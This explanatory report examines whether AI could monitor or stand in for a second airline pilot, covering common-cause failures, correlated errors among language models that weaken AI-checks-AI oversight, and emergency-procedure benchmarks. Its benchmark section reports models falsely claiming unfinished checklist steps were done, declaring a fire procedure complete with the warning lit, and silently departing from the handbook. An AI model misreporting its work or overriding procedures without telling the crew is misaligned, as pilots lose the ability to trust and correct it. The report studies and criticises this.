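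By October 2025 the drowsiness detector had reached level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning roughly that a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. Honeywell expected incapacitation detection to reach the same level in 2026. CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists the detector for "obvious" incapacitation at level 4 after a successful validation with pilots. Subtle incapacitation, the kind in Harper's study, is harder to detect.

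DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that DARWIN's partners also flew an "Introductory Digital Co-Pilot" with people on board and simulated several emergencies. Another part of the project estimates the pilot's task load. In its report on CORDIS, the project claims it can predict this load along a planned route "with a high degree of accuracy". If so, a monitor could use the forecast to hold back minor questions until the pilot was less busy.

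In JARVIS, a project by the avionics maker Collins, pilots flew a simulator with a digital assistant called AIR-DA. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that the researchers studied workload and situational awareness and asked the pilots how much they trusted the system. They were still evaluating the data at that point. Workload and trust are worth measuring, but they don't show whether the assistant catches errors, since a pilot can feel relaxed and confident with a monitor that misses them.

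These accounts of DARWIN and JARVIS give no detection rates or false-alarm rates. Honeywell's *Detecting Pilot Drowsiness & Making Flying Safer* comes closest, quoting a company engineer who says the system can "reliably" detect drowsiness, sleep and serious indisposition in simulator tests. The tests included pilots deprived of sleep, which is more realistic than asking people to nod off. But without the number of missed cases and false alarms, nobody outside the company can tell what "reliably" means. Zon and Roelen judged in 2025 that the systems they had identified were slower and less accurate than a fellow pilot.

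To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99% of pilot incapacitations, a developer needs about 300 cases with no misses. At the rate that Roelen and colleagues cite, airlines would have to fly more than 600 million hours to produce that many real cases. Developers must therefore rely on people acting out an incapacitation, and a Honeywell engineer concedes that a medical emergency is hard to simulate.

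Every normal flight tests whether the system raises false alarms. If about 3,000 flights passed without one, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1% per flight. An unnamed airline had been testing Honeywell's camera on an Airbus A321 for 18 months when AIN reported on it. At five flights a day, one aircraft would make about 2,700 flights in that time, so the trial may already be large enough to give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate.

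## When is an AI's cross-check independent?

A cross-check needs to be independent as well as accurate. A monitor that catches nearly every error in testing may catch far fewer in flight if the same fault or wrong input causes both the pilot and the monitor to err. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### What shared errors do to a check

Suppose a pilot makes an error in 1 of every 100 altitude settings, and a checker misses 1 error in 10. Over 10,000 settings, the pilot makes 100 errors, the checker catches 90, and 10 get through, or 1 in 1,000 settings. The calculation is valid only if the checker is equally likely to miss an error whatever caused it.

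Now suppose a fifth of the pilot's 100 errors come from a source that also misleads the checker, such as a garbled radio call. All 20 of those errors get through, along with 8 of the other 80, for a total of 28. That is 2.8 in 1,000, nearly three times as many as before. Even a checker that caught all of the other 80 would let through 20, or 2 in 1,000.

If the pilot errs with probability p, a share s of those errors also misleads the checker, and the checker misses a fraction m of the rest, then errors get through at a rate of p × (s + (1 − s) × m). Improving the checker reduces m, but the rate can't fall below p × s. The table shows how many errors get through when the pilot makes 100 in 10,000 settings.

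| Pilot's errors that also mislead the checker | Checker misses 10% of the rest | Checker misses 1% of the rest | Checker misses none of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 20% | 28 | 20.8 | 20 |
| 50% | 55 | 50.5 | 50 |

Halving the shared errors from 20% to 10%, with the original checker, would let 19 errors through, slightly fewer than if the checker caught every error that wasn't shared. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a similar limit for AI systems that check each other's claims. Adding more critics with the same blind spot can't take the error rate below that limit, but new evidence or a different kind of check can.

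Ordinary testing can miss this problem. If a developer inserts random wrong altitudes to see whether the checker notices, those errors have no cause in common with the checker's mistakes. The checker in the example would catch 90% of the inserted errors, but only 72% of the pilot's real ones. A better test would reproduce the causes of pilots' errors, including the noisy radio.

### What a pilot and a checker can share

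Two displays that take their airspeed from the same probe will agree even when ice has blocked it. Separate sensors help, but one event can still disable several of them. In 2010 an engine exploded on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports that the debris cut hundreds of cables and corrupted the sensor readings. The aircraft displayed a stream of advisories, including one to transfer fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored the bad advice and landed safely. An AI that received its data through the same cables would have had little basis for correcting the advisories unless it could work out which readings to distrust.

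A pilot and a checker can also rely on the same data. If a pilot answers a checklist item from memory of an earlier glance, as in an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, the checklist adds nothing. The same view can mislead two people too. *Cross-Checking Process* lists a night take-off at San Diego in 2021 in which a regional jet lined up with the lights along the runway's left edge instead of the centreline. Both pilots said they hadn't realised this until they found the damage after landing, although the aircraft had moved back onto the runway during the take-off.

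Shared assumptions are harder to spot because the pilot and the checker may interpret separate sources in the same way. EUROCONTROL's *Pilot-Controller Communications*, a 2004 briefing note from the European air-traffic organisation, warns that pilots may replace the number in a clearance with the one they expected. An AI trained on past flights may share that expectation. Most crews take a controller's silence after a readback as confirmation, although the controller may be too busy to reply. An AI programmed to treat an uncorrected readback as correct would make the same assumption.

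Finally, one party can influence the other's judgement. In the usual altitude check, the pilot flying speaks first, and a monitoring pilot who has just heard "six thousand" may find it harder to recall "eight thousand". An AI's answer can influence a pilot in the same way, through the automation bias discussed in a later section, and a pilot's answer can influence an LLM if it is in the text the model receives. The extreme case is checking one's own work, which Zon and Roelen didn't accept as a substitute for a second pilot.

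### What the AI has to hear for itself

In the altitude example, an AI that reads only the altitude window has nothing to compare the pilot's 6,000 with. It could warn about an altitude that is impossible or close to the ground, but it would pass any plausible mistake. If it then reported "altitude checked", the pilot might be worse off than with no check.

An experiment in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) has the same structure. The researchers gave a language model three reports from other AI assistants about a record with two possible values, and warned it that the reports might be wrong. They had chosen the true value at random and didn't let the model see the record, so no model, however capable, could have worked out the value from three wrong reports. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate step in which ordinary software read the record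 and wrote down its value, without asking the model to agree.

In the cockpit, the controller's instruction is the equivalent of the record. The table shows which mistakes an AI could detect from different sources, assuming it hears and reads correctly.

| What the AI compares with the altitude window | Pilot turns the knob too far | Pilot mishears the number | Pilot takes another aircraft's clearance | Controller clears the aircraft too low over high ground |
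|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No | No |
| The pilot's readback | Yes | No | No | No |
| The controller's radio call | Yes | Yes | Only if it also checks the call sign | No |
| The controller's radio call and a terrain map | Yes | Yes | Only if it also checks the call sign | Yes |

The call sign matters because, according to EUROCONTROL, aircraft often stray from their assigned altitude after a crew accepts a clearance meant for a flight with a similar call sign. An AI could transcribe "eight thousand" correctly and still confirm a clearance meant for another flight.

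Listening to the controller doesn't make the AI fully independent of the pilot, because radio calls that are hard for the pilot to understand are usually hard for the AI too. Suppose one call in ten is noisy. The pilot makes errors on 5.5% of noisy calls and 0.5% of clear ones, while the AI misses 55% of those errors on noisy calls and 5% on clear ones. Averaged over all calls, the pilot errs 1% of the time and the AI has a 10% chance of missing an error. If the two rates were independent, 1 error per 1,000 calls would go uncaught. But more than half of the pilot's errors occur on noisy calls, where the AI misses most of them, so the actual figure is a little over 3. This happens even if neither influences the other.

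Two listeners can both be wrong and still expose the error if they mishear differently. If the pilot hears "six thousand" and the AI hears "nine thousand", the mismatch should prompt somebody to ask the controller.

Designers face a difficult choice about whether speech-recognition software should use the planned route to guess words it can't make out. The guesses will often be right, but if the pilot made a mistake because they expected the planned route, the software may make the same one. Suppose that using the route halves the AI's ordinary misses, from 10% to 5%, but raises the share of the pilot's errors that it also makes from 5% to 20%. By the earlier formula, the number of errors that get through would rise from 14.5 to 24 per 10,000 settings, even though the software would transcribe more calls correctly.

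### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software acts on a single sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional flight-control software, not AI. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

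MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the wing's angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was too steep. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the angle was normal. The pilots countered it more than 20 times, but it kept activating, and they eventually lost control. A false reading from one sensor also triggered MCAS on the Ethiopian flight.

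The false reading also set off the stall warning on the captain's side and distorted the airspeed and altitude displayed there, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both. These abnormal indications all had the same cause, so they couldn't confirm each other. The first officer's instruments used the other sensor.

The pilots were the remaining safeguard against MCAS, but Boeing's crew manual didn't explain the system before the first crash. They had to deal with its effects while also attending to other warnings.

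The Boeing 737 MAX already had the second angle-of-attack sensor it needed for a cross-check. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing also restricted how often and how strongly MCAS could activate, which limits the damage if both sensors are wrong in the same way. An AI crew member that could change the altitude setting would need similar protection against acting on a single misheard radio call.

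### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A developer could have one LLM interpret the controller's instruction and another check the interpretation. The second model adds less if the two often make the same mistake, and recent research suggests that they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

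Models can share more errors than chance would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for how tempting each wrong answer was and still found more shared failure than expected, on average, among the 38 models they tested.

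Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better of two responses and was right 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, so a model checking another would miss most of the other's errors.

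Part of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong key marks every accurate model wrong on the same question. The tasks were also very different from aviation work. The 60% figure is therefore a reason to test for shared errors in the cockpit, but not an estimate of how common they would be there.

It is probably worse for a model to check its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and then judged wrong answers without being told which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weaker models' errors are easier to catch because they more often include obvious faults such as self-contradiction. A check that works well on a weak model may therefore work less well on its more capable successor.

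Agreement among many models is also weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. The nine provided about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, which is debatable for ambiguous sentences. People also shared errors, but to a lesser extent, with ten human answers worth about four to six independent ones.

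Correlated checks can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining models improves accuracy to the extent that their errors differ. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. In a million test cases, at least two of the 48 AI-written programs tested failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unusual clearance with two plausible readings could cause a similar shared failure in the cockpit.

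These studies compare models with one another, so they are weak evidence about an AI that checks a pilot. That AI could be more independent than a second pilot, who has had much the same training and gets tired on the same night flight. To find out, researchers would have to give pilots and the AI the same difficult radio calls and count how often both made the same error.

### What independence costs

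Separate sensors are the most direct remedy, but they make the system unavailable more often. Software that needs two sensors to agree stops working when they disagree, because it can't determine which is wrong. If each sensor fails on 1 flight in 10,000, the software will stop working on about 2 flights in 10,000, but it will rarely act on a false reading. A third sensor lets the software reject a single faulty reading by majority vote, but adds a part to buy, install, certify and maintain. If one event could damage all three, the aircraft also needs separate wiring.

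With a separate data path, the AI would receive the controller's voice directly from the radio instead of reading what the pilot entered. The manufacturer would have to connect the AI to the radio system and show that a fault in the AI couldn't disrupt that system. The AI would also sometimes mishear the controller and flag a mismatch when the pilot's entry was correct. At the 1% mishearing rate used earlier, about 18% of flights would have at least one such false alarm.

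An independent cross-check isn't always worth the drawbacks. When a clearance arrives as text, the aircraft could load the altitude into the autopilot automatically. An AI that read the same message could then confirm only that the aircraft had copied it correctly. If the pilot entered the altitude by hand, the AI would have a separate action to check, but the pilot would also have new chances to make a mistake. Automatic loading could well prevent more errors than the cross-check would catch.

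To keep the AI from influencing the pilot, a designer could have the pilot commit to an answer before the AI shows its own. For an altitude, the pilot would say "eight thousand" first. At five seconds per answer, doing this for 20 clearances would add less than two minutes to the pilot's work on a flight, though some of that time would fall when the pilot was busiest. For a diversion, the pilot might need several minutes to choose an airport and could waste that time considering one that the AI's data showed was closed. The AI could announce such facts at once and hold back only its recommendation. In a sudden emergency, even a short delay may be too dangerous.

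Keeping the pilot from influencing the AI is easier. The AI can transcribe the clearance without access to the altitude window, and ordinary software can then compare the two altitudes. The AI loses some context that might have helped it understand a noisy call.

If the design needs a second model, the developer can choose one that fails differently. Tieman and Markou found that the most dissimilar pairs of models had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs, though they didn't test whether choosing models this way makes a system more reliable. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a group of six strong ones and roughly doubled the group's independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 models to 3.8. But on the same test, a majority vote of the three models from different companies was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group. In a cockpit,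 a weaker second model might also raise more false alarms.

Another option is to go back to the source. For groups of AI judges, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking the riskier unanimous verdicts against evidence instead of adding more judges. If an altitude is uncertain, the pilot can ask the controller to repeat the clearance. That takes a few seconds of radio time, and on a busy frequency other crews may have to wait.

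## Can an AI be relied on to follow procedures?

The monitoring pilot runs the checklists as well as watching for errors. In an emergency, that can mean setting a dozen or more switches in the right order, and the procedures differ between aircraft types. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University in China tested whether LLMs can carry out these procedures. They put 12 models in the monitoring pilot's role in a simulated cockpit and gave them 73 emergencies to handle.

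### How the test works

The cockpit is a text simulation of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44 Seminole. A model can list the controls, read an instrument, set a switch or lever, and declare that it has finished. It can also look up weather, airports and regulations. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft, gives one instruction at the start and then takes no further part.

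The model can't directly set some conditions, such as whether a fire is still burning. The simulator changes them only after the model has taken the actions that the aircraft's handbook requires. In the electrical-fire tasks, the fire keeps burning until the model has cut the power, closed the vents and used the extinguisher, even if the model has already announced that the fire is out.

A run counts as a success only if the model meets every goal of the procedure and breaks no safety rules. The 73 tasks contain 259 safety rules, each traceable to a handbook. For instance, they forbid shutting down the engine that still works or letting outside air into the cabin before a fire is out. A violation still counts if the model later corrects it, and the simulator doesn't alert the model to violations.

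The standard is strict because both the order of the steps and the last items on a checklist matter. If a pilot shuts down the working engine of a twin and then restarts it, every lever ends up in the right place, but the aircraft has no power for a while. After an electrical fire in the Cessna, a pilot who needs electricity to reach an airport should re-arm the standby battery while restoring power. Leaving it off does no harm unless the main supply fails again, in which case the backup won't be available.

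### Seven runs in ten

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its runs, and the weakest model succeeded in 12.3%. Every model attempted each task three times. The table shows seven of the 12 models, and its third column shows how often each would succeed three times in a row if all the tasks were equally hard for it.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes, if all were equally hard | Tasks with three successes, actual | Runs with no safety violation |
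|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 38% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 21% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 20% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 15% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 10% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 2% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of runs. If its failures were spread evenly across tasks, it would succeed in all three runs on about 38% of them (0.726 cubed). The actual figure was higher, at 53.4%, because its failures clustered on certain tasks. It succeeded every time on 39 of the 73 tasks, but in only 42 of 102 runs on the other 34. It handled an engine fire in the Cessna correctly in all six runs, but an engine fire in the Piper in only one of 12.

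Running a model several times helps less when its errors cluster in the same tasks. A developer could have three copies of a model each propose the next step, and let the system act only when at least two agreed. This would remove many random slips but do little for the Piper's engine fire, where most copies would be wrong together. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed a goal or broke a rule, it did so again in another run of the same task 65% of the time, compared with 88% for Qwen3.7-Max.

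In two thirds of the 1,604 failed runs across all 12 models, the model achieved the critical goals but left another part of the procedure undone. About a third missed a critical goal, and only 20 runs completed the whole task but broke a safety rule. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 60 of its 219 runs but met the critical goals in 54 of those failures. It broke a rule in six runs.

Some models claimed to have completed checklist steps that they had never carried out. An unfinished checklist is much less serious than an aircraft fire, but it is hard to notice, because the pilot flying has handed over the checklist to concentrate on flying and will probably accept a report that it is complete.

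### An electrical fire

Yuan and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in the reasoning that four of the models produced in 557 failed runs. The most common problem was inconsistency, which appeared in 54% of these runs. The model skipped a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind, or later undid a correct setting, with no explanation in its reasoning. In 39%, the reasoning included an explanation, but the model acted on it in a way that contradicted the handbook.

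In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro handles an electrical fire in a Cessna. The procedure starts with switching off the standby battery, but the model leaves it on, reasoning that it "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation". It carries out nearly all the other steps for putting out the fire, including cutting the main power, closing the vents and discharging the extinguisher.

Because the battery is still supplying power, the simulated fire keeps burning and the warning stays lit. The model checks the warning five times. It also reads the position of the battery switch and moves on. It supposes that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things" and doesn't look for a missed step. It then commits five violations by opening the vents and turning the main power and the avionics back on, and declares the procedure complete with the fire warning still lit.

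A human crew could make the same mistake, since pilots also explain away warnings that don't fit what they think is happening. The Helios crew, for example, mistook a pressurisation warning for a different alarm. In this case, though, comparing the switches with the written procedure would have exposed the error at once.

### Plausible reasons, wrong aircraft

The same mistaken reasons turned up in several models. For an engine fire, the Piper's handbook says to open the cowl flap, which controls the cooling air around the engine, but three of the four models closed it to starve the fire of oxygen. When the voltage is too high in the Cessna, the handbook says to turn off the first set of avionics immediately to reduce the electrical load. All four models left it on because a pilot needs radios and navigation.

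When a propeller ran too fast, three models diagnosed a failure of its speed control and shut down the engine. One did this at 2,710 revolutions per minute, 10 above the limit. The Piper's procedure is to reduce the throttle and airspeed and keep the engine running.

At least three of the four models shared a reason of this kind in four groups of emergencies, which contained 20 tasks. Yuan and colleagues compared these 20 tasks with 20 others on which the four weakest models had about the same success rate, roughly 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the tasks with shared reasons and 80% on the comparison tasks. Across the 12 models, a 10-point rise in overall success went with a rise of about 4 points on the tasks with shared reasons and 14 points on the comparison tasks.

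Yuan and colleagues picked the four groups after seeing where four of the models had gone wrong, so those models' low scores in this comparison are partly a result of the selection. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't one of those models, which makes its result more convincing, but nobody read its reasoning, so it may have failed for other reasons.

Among the four models whose reasoning Yuan and colleagues read, missed goals and broken rules with no stated reason fell from 526 for the weakest model to 114 for the strongest, while those with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164. Better models seem to miss fewer steps through oversight, but in this sample they were about as likely as weaker ones to give a reason for departing from the correct step. If that holds more widely, developers can't rely on better models alone to solve the problem. A second LLM is also a poor checker for these errors, since it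 may well accept the same bad reason.

### What the score leaves out

The models had to work from memory, with neither the text of the emergency procedures nor a tool for looking them up. Pilots, by contrast, memorise the immediate actions, which the Cessna handbook prints in bold, and can read the rest. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model recalls and carries out a procedure, which is harder than carrying out one it can read.

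Yuan and colleagues also didn't test any pilots on the 73 tasks, so the 72.6% doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better or worse than a qualified pilot working under the same conditions. Berman's observations of airline crews don't provide that comparison, because those crews were mostly flying normal flights with a checklist available.

The instructions told the models not to ask the captain questions, so the test removed one of the crew's main defences against error. In an airliner, a pilot about to shut down an engine would normally say which one and wait for the other pilot to confirm it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never told its captain that it intended to leave the battery on.

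Other limits could make the results look too good. Both aircraft are simple compared with an airliner, and their handbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training, whereas airlines' own manuals are often private. The simulator also gives the same result for the same sequence of actions however long the model takes, so the test doesn't penalize delays that might do serious harm in a real fire.

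Newer models have appeared since the test and may score higher. The 12 also included none from Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

Knowing about aviation isn't enough for a model to succeed in the cockpit. On 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions, six of the models scored between 74% and 89%. Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar scores, but Qwen succeeded in 18.7% of its cockpit runs and DeepSeek in 46.1%. An exam like those pilots take would therefore be a poor way to approve an AI for checklist work.

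The benchmark left the flying to the captain partly because of earlier results on predicting an aircraft's path. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 41 large language models (LLMs) could predict an aircraft's next position and attitude from its recent ones, using 708 segments of real flights in light aircraft. In a more detailed comparison, the LLMs had an average error of between 11 and 14, compared with 7 for the best specialised forecasting program. The LLMs were worst in climb and approach, when speed, height and configuration change together.

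PilotBench also scores "instruction following", and leading models did well on it. But the score measures whether a model fills in every field of its answer, with valid values and in the right format. One small model scored 70% although only 0.7% of its values were valid, because its answers were complete and correctly formatted. The leading models' scores show that they can report in a fixed format, which is useful in a cockpit, but they aren't evidence that the models can follow a procedure.

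### With the handbook supplied

An obvious remedy for a model's faulty memory is to give it the manual. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) did this in a simulated Airbus A320. When a warning comes on or the pilot asks a question, the software collects the aircraft's warnings and flight data, finds the ten most relevant passages in its documents, and sends all of this to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which writes advice for the pilot. The pilot takes all the actions.

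Three professional pilots tried the system in two emergencies. In one, fuel became unbalanced between the wings, and the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. The pilots liked that it combined the aircraft's condition with nearby weather and runways. They also wanted it to speak and to use airport notices, which it didn't have. Without those notices, it couldn't have warned the A350 crews in the European experiment that Lisbon was closed.

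The trial provides little evidence about reliability because it involved three pilots and did not count wrong advice. Searching for passages also adds a source of error, because the model may retrieve the procedure for a similar fault or miss a passage of the right one. Its advice may be equally fluent in either case.

The same Stanford group has since run a larger test, in which 24 pilots from the US Air Force's test pilot school flew a Learjet through two scenarios, once with an assistant that searches manuals and checklists and once without it (Beach, 2026, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*). The researchers measured workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed obscure failures. They were still analysing the results in January 2026.

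A simulator experiment from 2025 gives more reason for caution. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues recruited 23 pilots and recreated the conditions of fatal accidents at a mountain airport in hot weather. One group could question an LLM, Claude 3 Opus, which could search the aircraft's manuals and other flying material. The other group had LISA, a program that combines fixed rules with machine learning from accident reports. LISA monitored the flight data and gave pilots information without being asked.

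In the first scenario, the engine was producing slightly too little power, which the pilot could see only from the engine's speed. The right decision was to abandon the take-off, which 80% of the LISA group and nobody in the LLM group did. In the second, the engine worked normally, but the pilot had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb clear of the mountains. The handbook called for flaps up, contrary to what most pilots learn in training aircraft. In the LLM group, 36% succeeded, compared with everyone in the LISA group.

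Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to the LLM. But most of the difference probably comes from how the two systems worked. A pilot who hasn't noticed the weak engine won't ask the chatbot about it, however good its manual is. LISA also received live data from the simulator, and its developers had built it to recognise situations like past accidents, which suited it to these scenarios because they were copied from past accidents. No group flew without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the LLM was worse than having no assistant.

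None of these tests measures how often a model would complete the procedures in AeroCopilotBench if it were given the right checklist. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply by rerunning the same 73 tasks with the checklist text supplied. Many of the models that closed the cowl flap would probably open it if they were given the line "Cowl flap: open". Some might still reason that they should skip the step, as people occasionally do even with the checklist in their hands.

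### The checklist that doesn't forget

Airliners already have non-AI technology for following procedures. According to Mohrmann, the fault-management system can automatically bring up the checklist for a failure, and a digital checklist can detect the state of several aircraft systems and track which items the crew has completed.

In the electrical fire, such a checklist would show "Standby battery: off" as its first item. If a sensor on the switch reported that the battery was still armed, the item would stay open, regardless of any argument about normal operation. The software would do the same on every flight.

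An LLM working from memory has to get each step right almost every time to complete a long procedure reliably. Suppose a procedure has 15 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the procedure without error only 74% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole procedure, it needs to get each step right 99.93% of the time. Conventional software can largely eliminate this problem by storing the list and not marking it complete until every item is done.

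Fixed checklists also have weaknesses. They can confirm only what the aircraft can sense, and they depend on the fault-management system to identify the right fault. They also work badly when a step depends on information outside their data. In the Cessna's high-voltage procedure, for example, the pilot turns off the second set of avionics unless the aircraft is in cloud. A person can check for cloud by looking out of the window, and an AI might be able to tell from a camera or a current weather report.

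The conventional checklist and the LLM could therefore work together reasonably well. The checklist could hold the approved steps and track their completion, while the LLM could help the crew choose between checklists, answer questions about an item, and point out a condition that might apply. This arrangement protects against forgotten or invented steps, but gives much less protection if the crew has the wrong checklist or if the right one doesn't suit the damage.

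### When the procedure is wrong

Qantas Flight 32, the A380 flight on which an engine exploded in 2010, was such a case. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) credits the crew with completing the required actions for many failures. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed 53 faults, according to Mohrmann, whereas a demanding training exercise has two or three.

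The crew began by following the checklists closely. The captain kept control of the aircraft and had the first officer start the procedures on the screen. They shut down the engine and tried to discharge its two fire extinguisher bottles, but got no confirmation that either had worked. They repeated the procedure for each bottle, still without confirmation, and went on to the next step. Flying debris had damaged about 650 wires, so a digital checklist that required a signal from the bottles would have been stuck at this point.

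Because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, the pilots decided to circle near Singapore while they worked through the messages. They kept reviewing that decision. They told the controller they needed about 30 minutes, but the first round of procedures took about 50. Meanwhile, the second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel streaming from the left wing.

The engine-failure procedure had included a transfer of fuel, which the crew started. When later messages about the fuel system appeared, they decided not to transfer any more because they no longer trusted the system to hold it. The flight is famous for this departure from procedure, but the crew carried out nearly everything on the list and declined only one kind of action, which they had specific evidence was dangerous. The ATSB found that they had acted in accordance with standard operating procedures.

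They also had more help than usual, because two extra captains were in the cockpit for a training check. With five pilots there, one person could leave to inspect the wing. Taking their time was risky, though. Mohrmann writes that the aircraft landed only thirty minutes before its growing fuel imbalance would have made it uncontrollable.

Departing from procedure can also cause an accident. On AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320, a fault kept returning in the system that limits the rudder's movement. The crew reset the system as the procedure required, but after the fourth warning the captain pulled the circuit breakers of two flight-control computers, a reset Airbus didn't list as permitted in flight. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled without the crew noticing, and it stalled and crashed. Mohrmann reports that investigators suspected the captain was copying a repair he had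 seen on the ground.

His reason was plausible, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was when it left the battery on. The model and the Qantas crew both decided that an instruction from the aircraft's designers didn't suit the situation. But the crew had an independent reason to distrust the fuel system, because a colleague had seen the leak. The model had only a guess about why a warning was still lit, and the evidence it had suggested otherwise.

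An AI crew member on the Qantas flight should have stopped at the fuel transfer and questioned it aloud. It might have said that the procedure called for moving fuel into the left wing, that the left wing was leaking, and that it recommended waiting. The captain would then decide, and the item would stay on the list as postponed so the crew could return to it. The AI shouldn't silently skip the step, even if its reasoning is sound, because the pilots would believe the fuel was moving when it wasn't. It should also never operate a system in a way the procedures don't provide for, as the AirAsia captain did, unless a pilot explicitly decides on it.

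This rule would also have helped in the electrical fire. If the model had been required to announce "I'm leaving the standby battery armed, against the checklist", the captain would have had a good chance to say no. Announcing deviations does slow the crew down, and in some emergencies there's no time to discuss a step. The AI should then carry out the immediate actions as written, since designers and test pilots worked them out in advance for that situation.

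This strictness is justified because procedures are rarely wrong. Suppose the handbook is unsuitable in 1 emergency in 1,000, and an AI recognises 90% of those cases but wrongly judges the procedure unsuitable in 5% of the others. In 100,000 emergencies, it would depart from procedure correctly 90 times and wrongly about 5,000 times, so fewer than 2% of its departures would be right. The 5% is optimistic for current models. The four models whose reasoning Yuan and colleagues examined contradicted the handbook for a stated reason in about a quarter of all their runs.

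Mohrmann would have pilots judge whether a procedure fits. He wants them to use each checklist to learn what the aircraft can still do, and he cites researchers who doubt that AI can fully reproduce human reasoning about causes. His proposal is untested, and the Qantas crew's success with five pilots doesn't show that one pilot and an AI would manage. AeroCopilotBench can't show whether an AI could make this judgment, because it treats the handbook as correct in every task and counts every departure as a failure, so a model that followed the list blindly would get full marks. To find out whether an AI can recognise a case like the leaking wing, researchers would have to add tasks in which a written step is dangerous, mixed with many more in which the step only looks dangerous.

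## Which crew tasks can be delegated to an AI?

An AI that gets some emergency procedures wrong may still be useful in the cockpit, because an airline could delegate only some of the second pilot's tasks to it. For example, the AI could make the altitude callouts without being allowed to operate the engine controls.

### Five questions to ask about a task

Evidence on human crews, monitoring systems and language models suggests five questions for deciding whether to delegate a task to an AI. These questions are a proposed test, not an established standard.

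A task is predictable if someone can write down the right action in advance, as with a callout 1,000 feet before the cleared altitude. Predictable tasks can be rare. Cabins seldom lose pressure at 35,000 feet, but when they do, the right response is nearly always to put on oxygen masks and descend.

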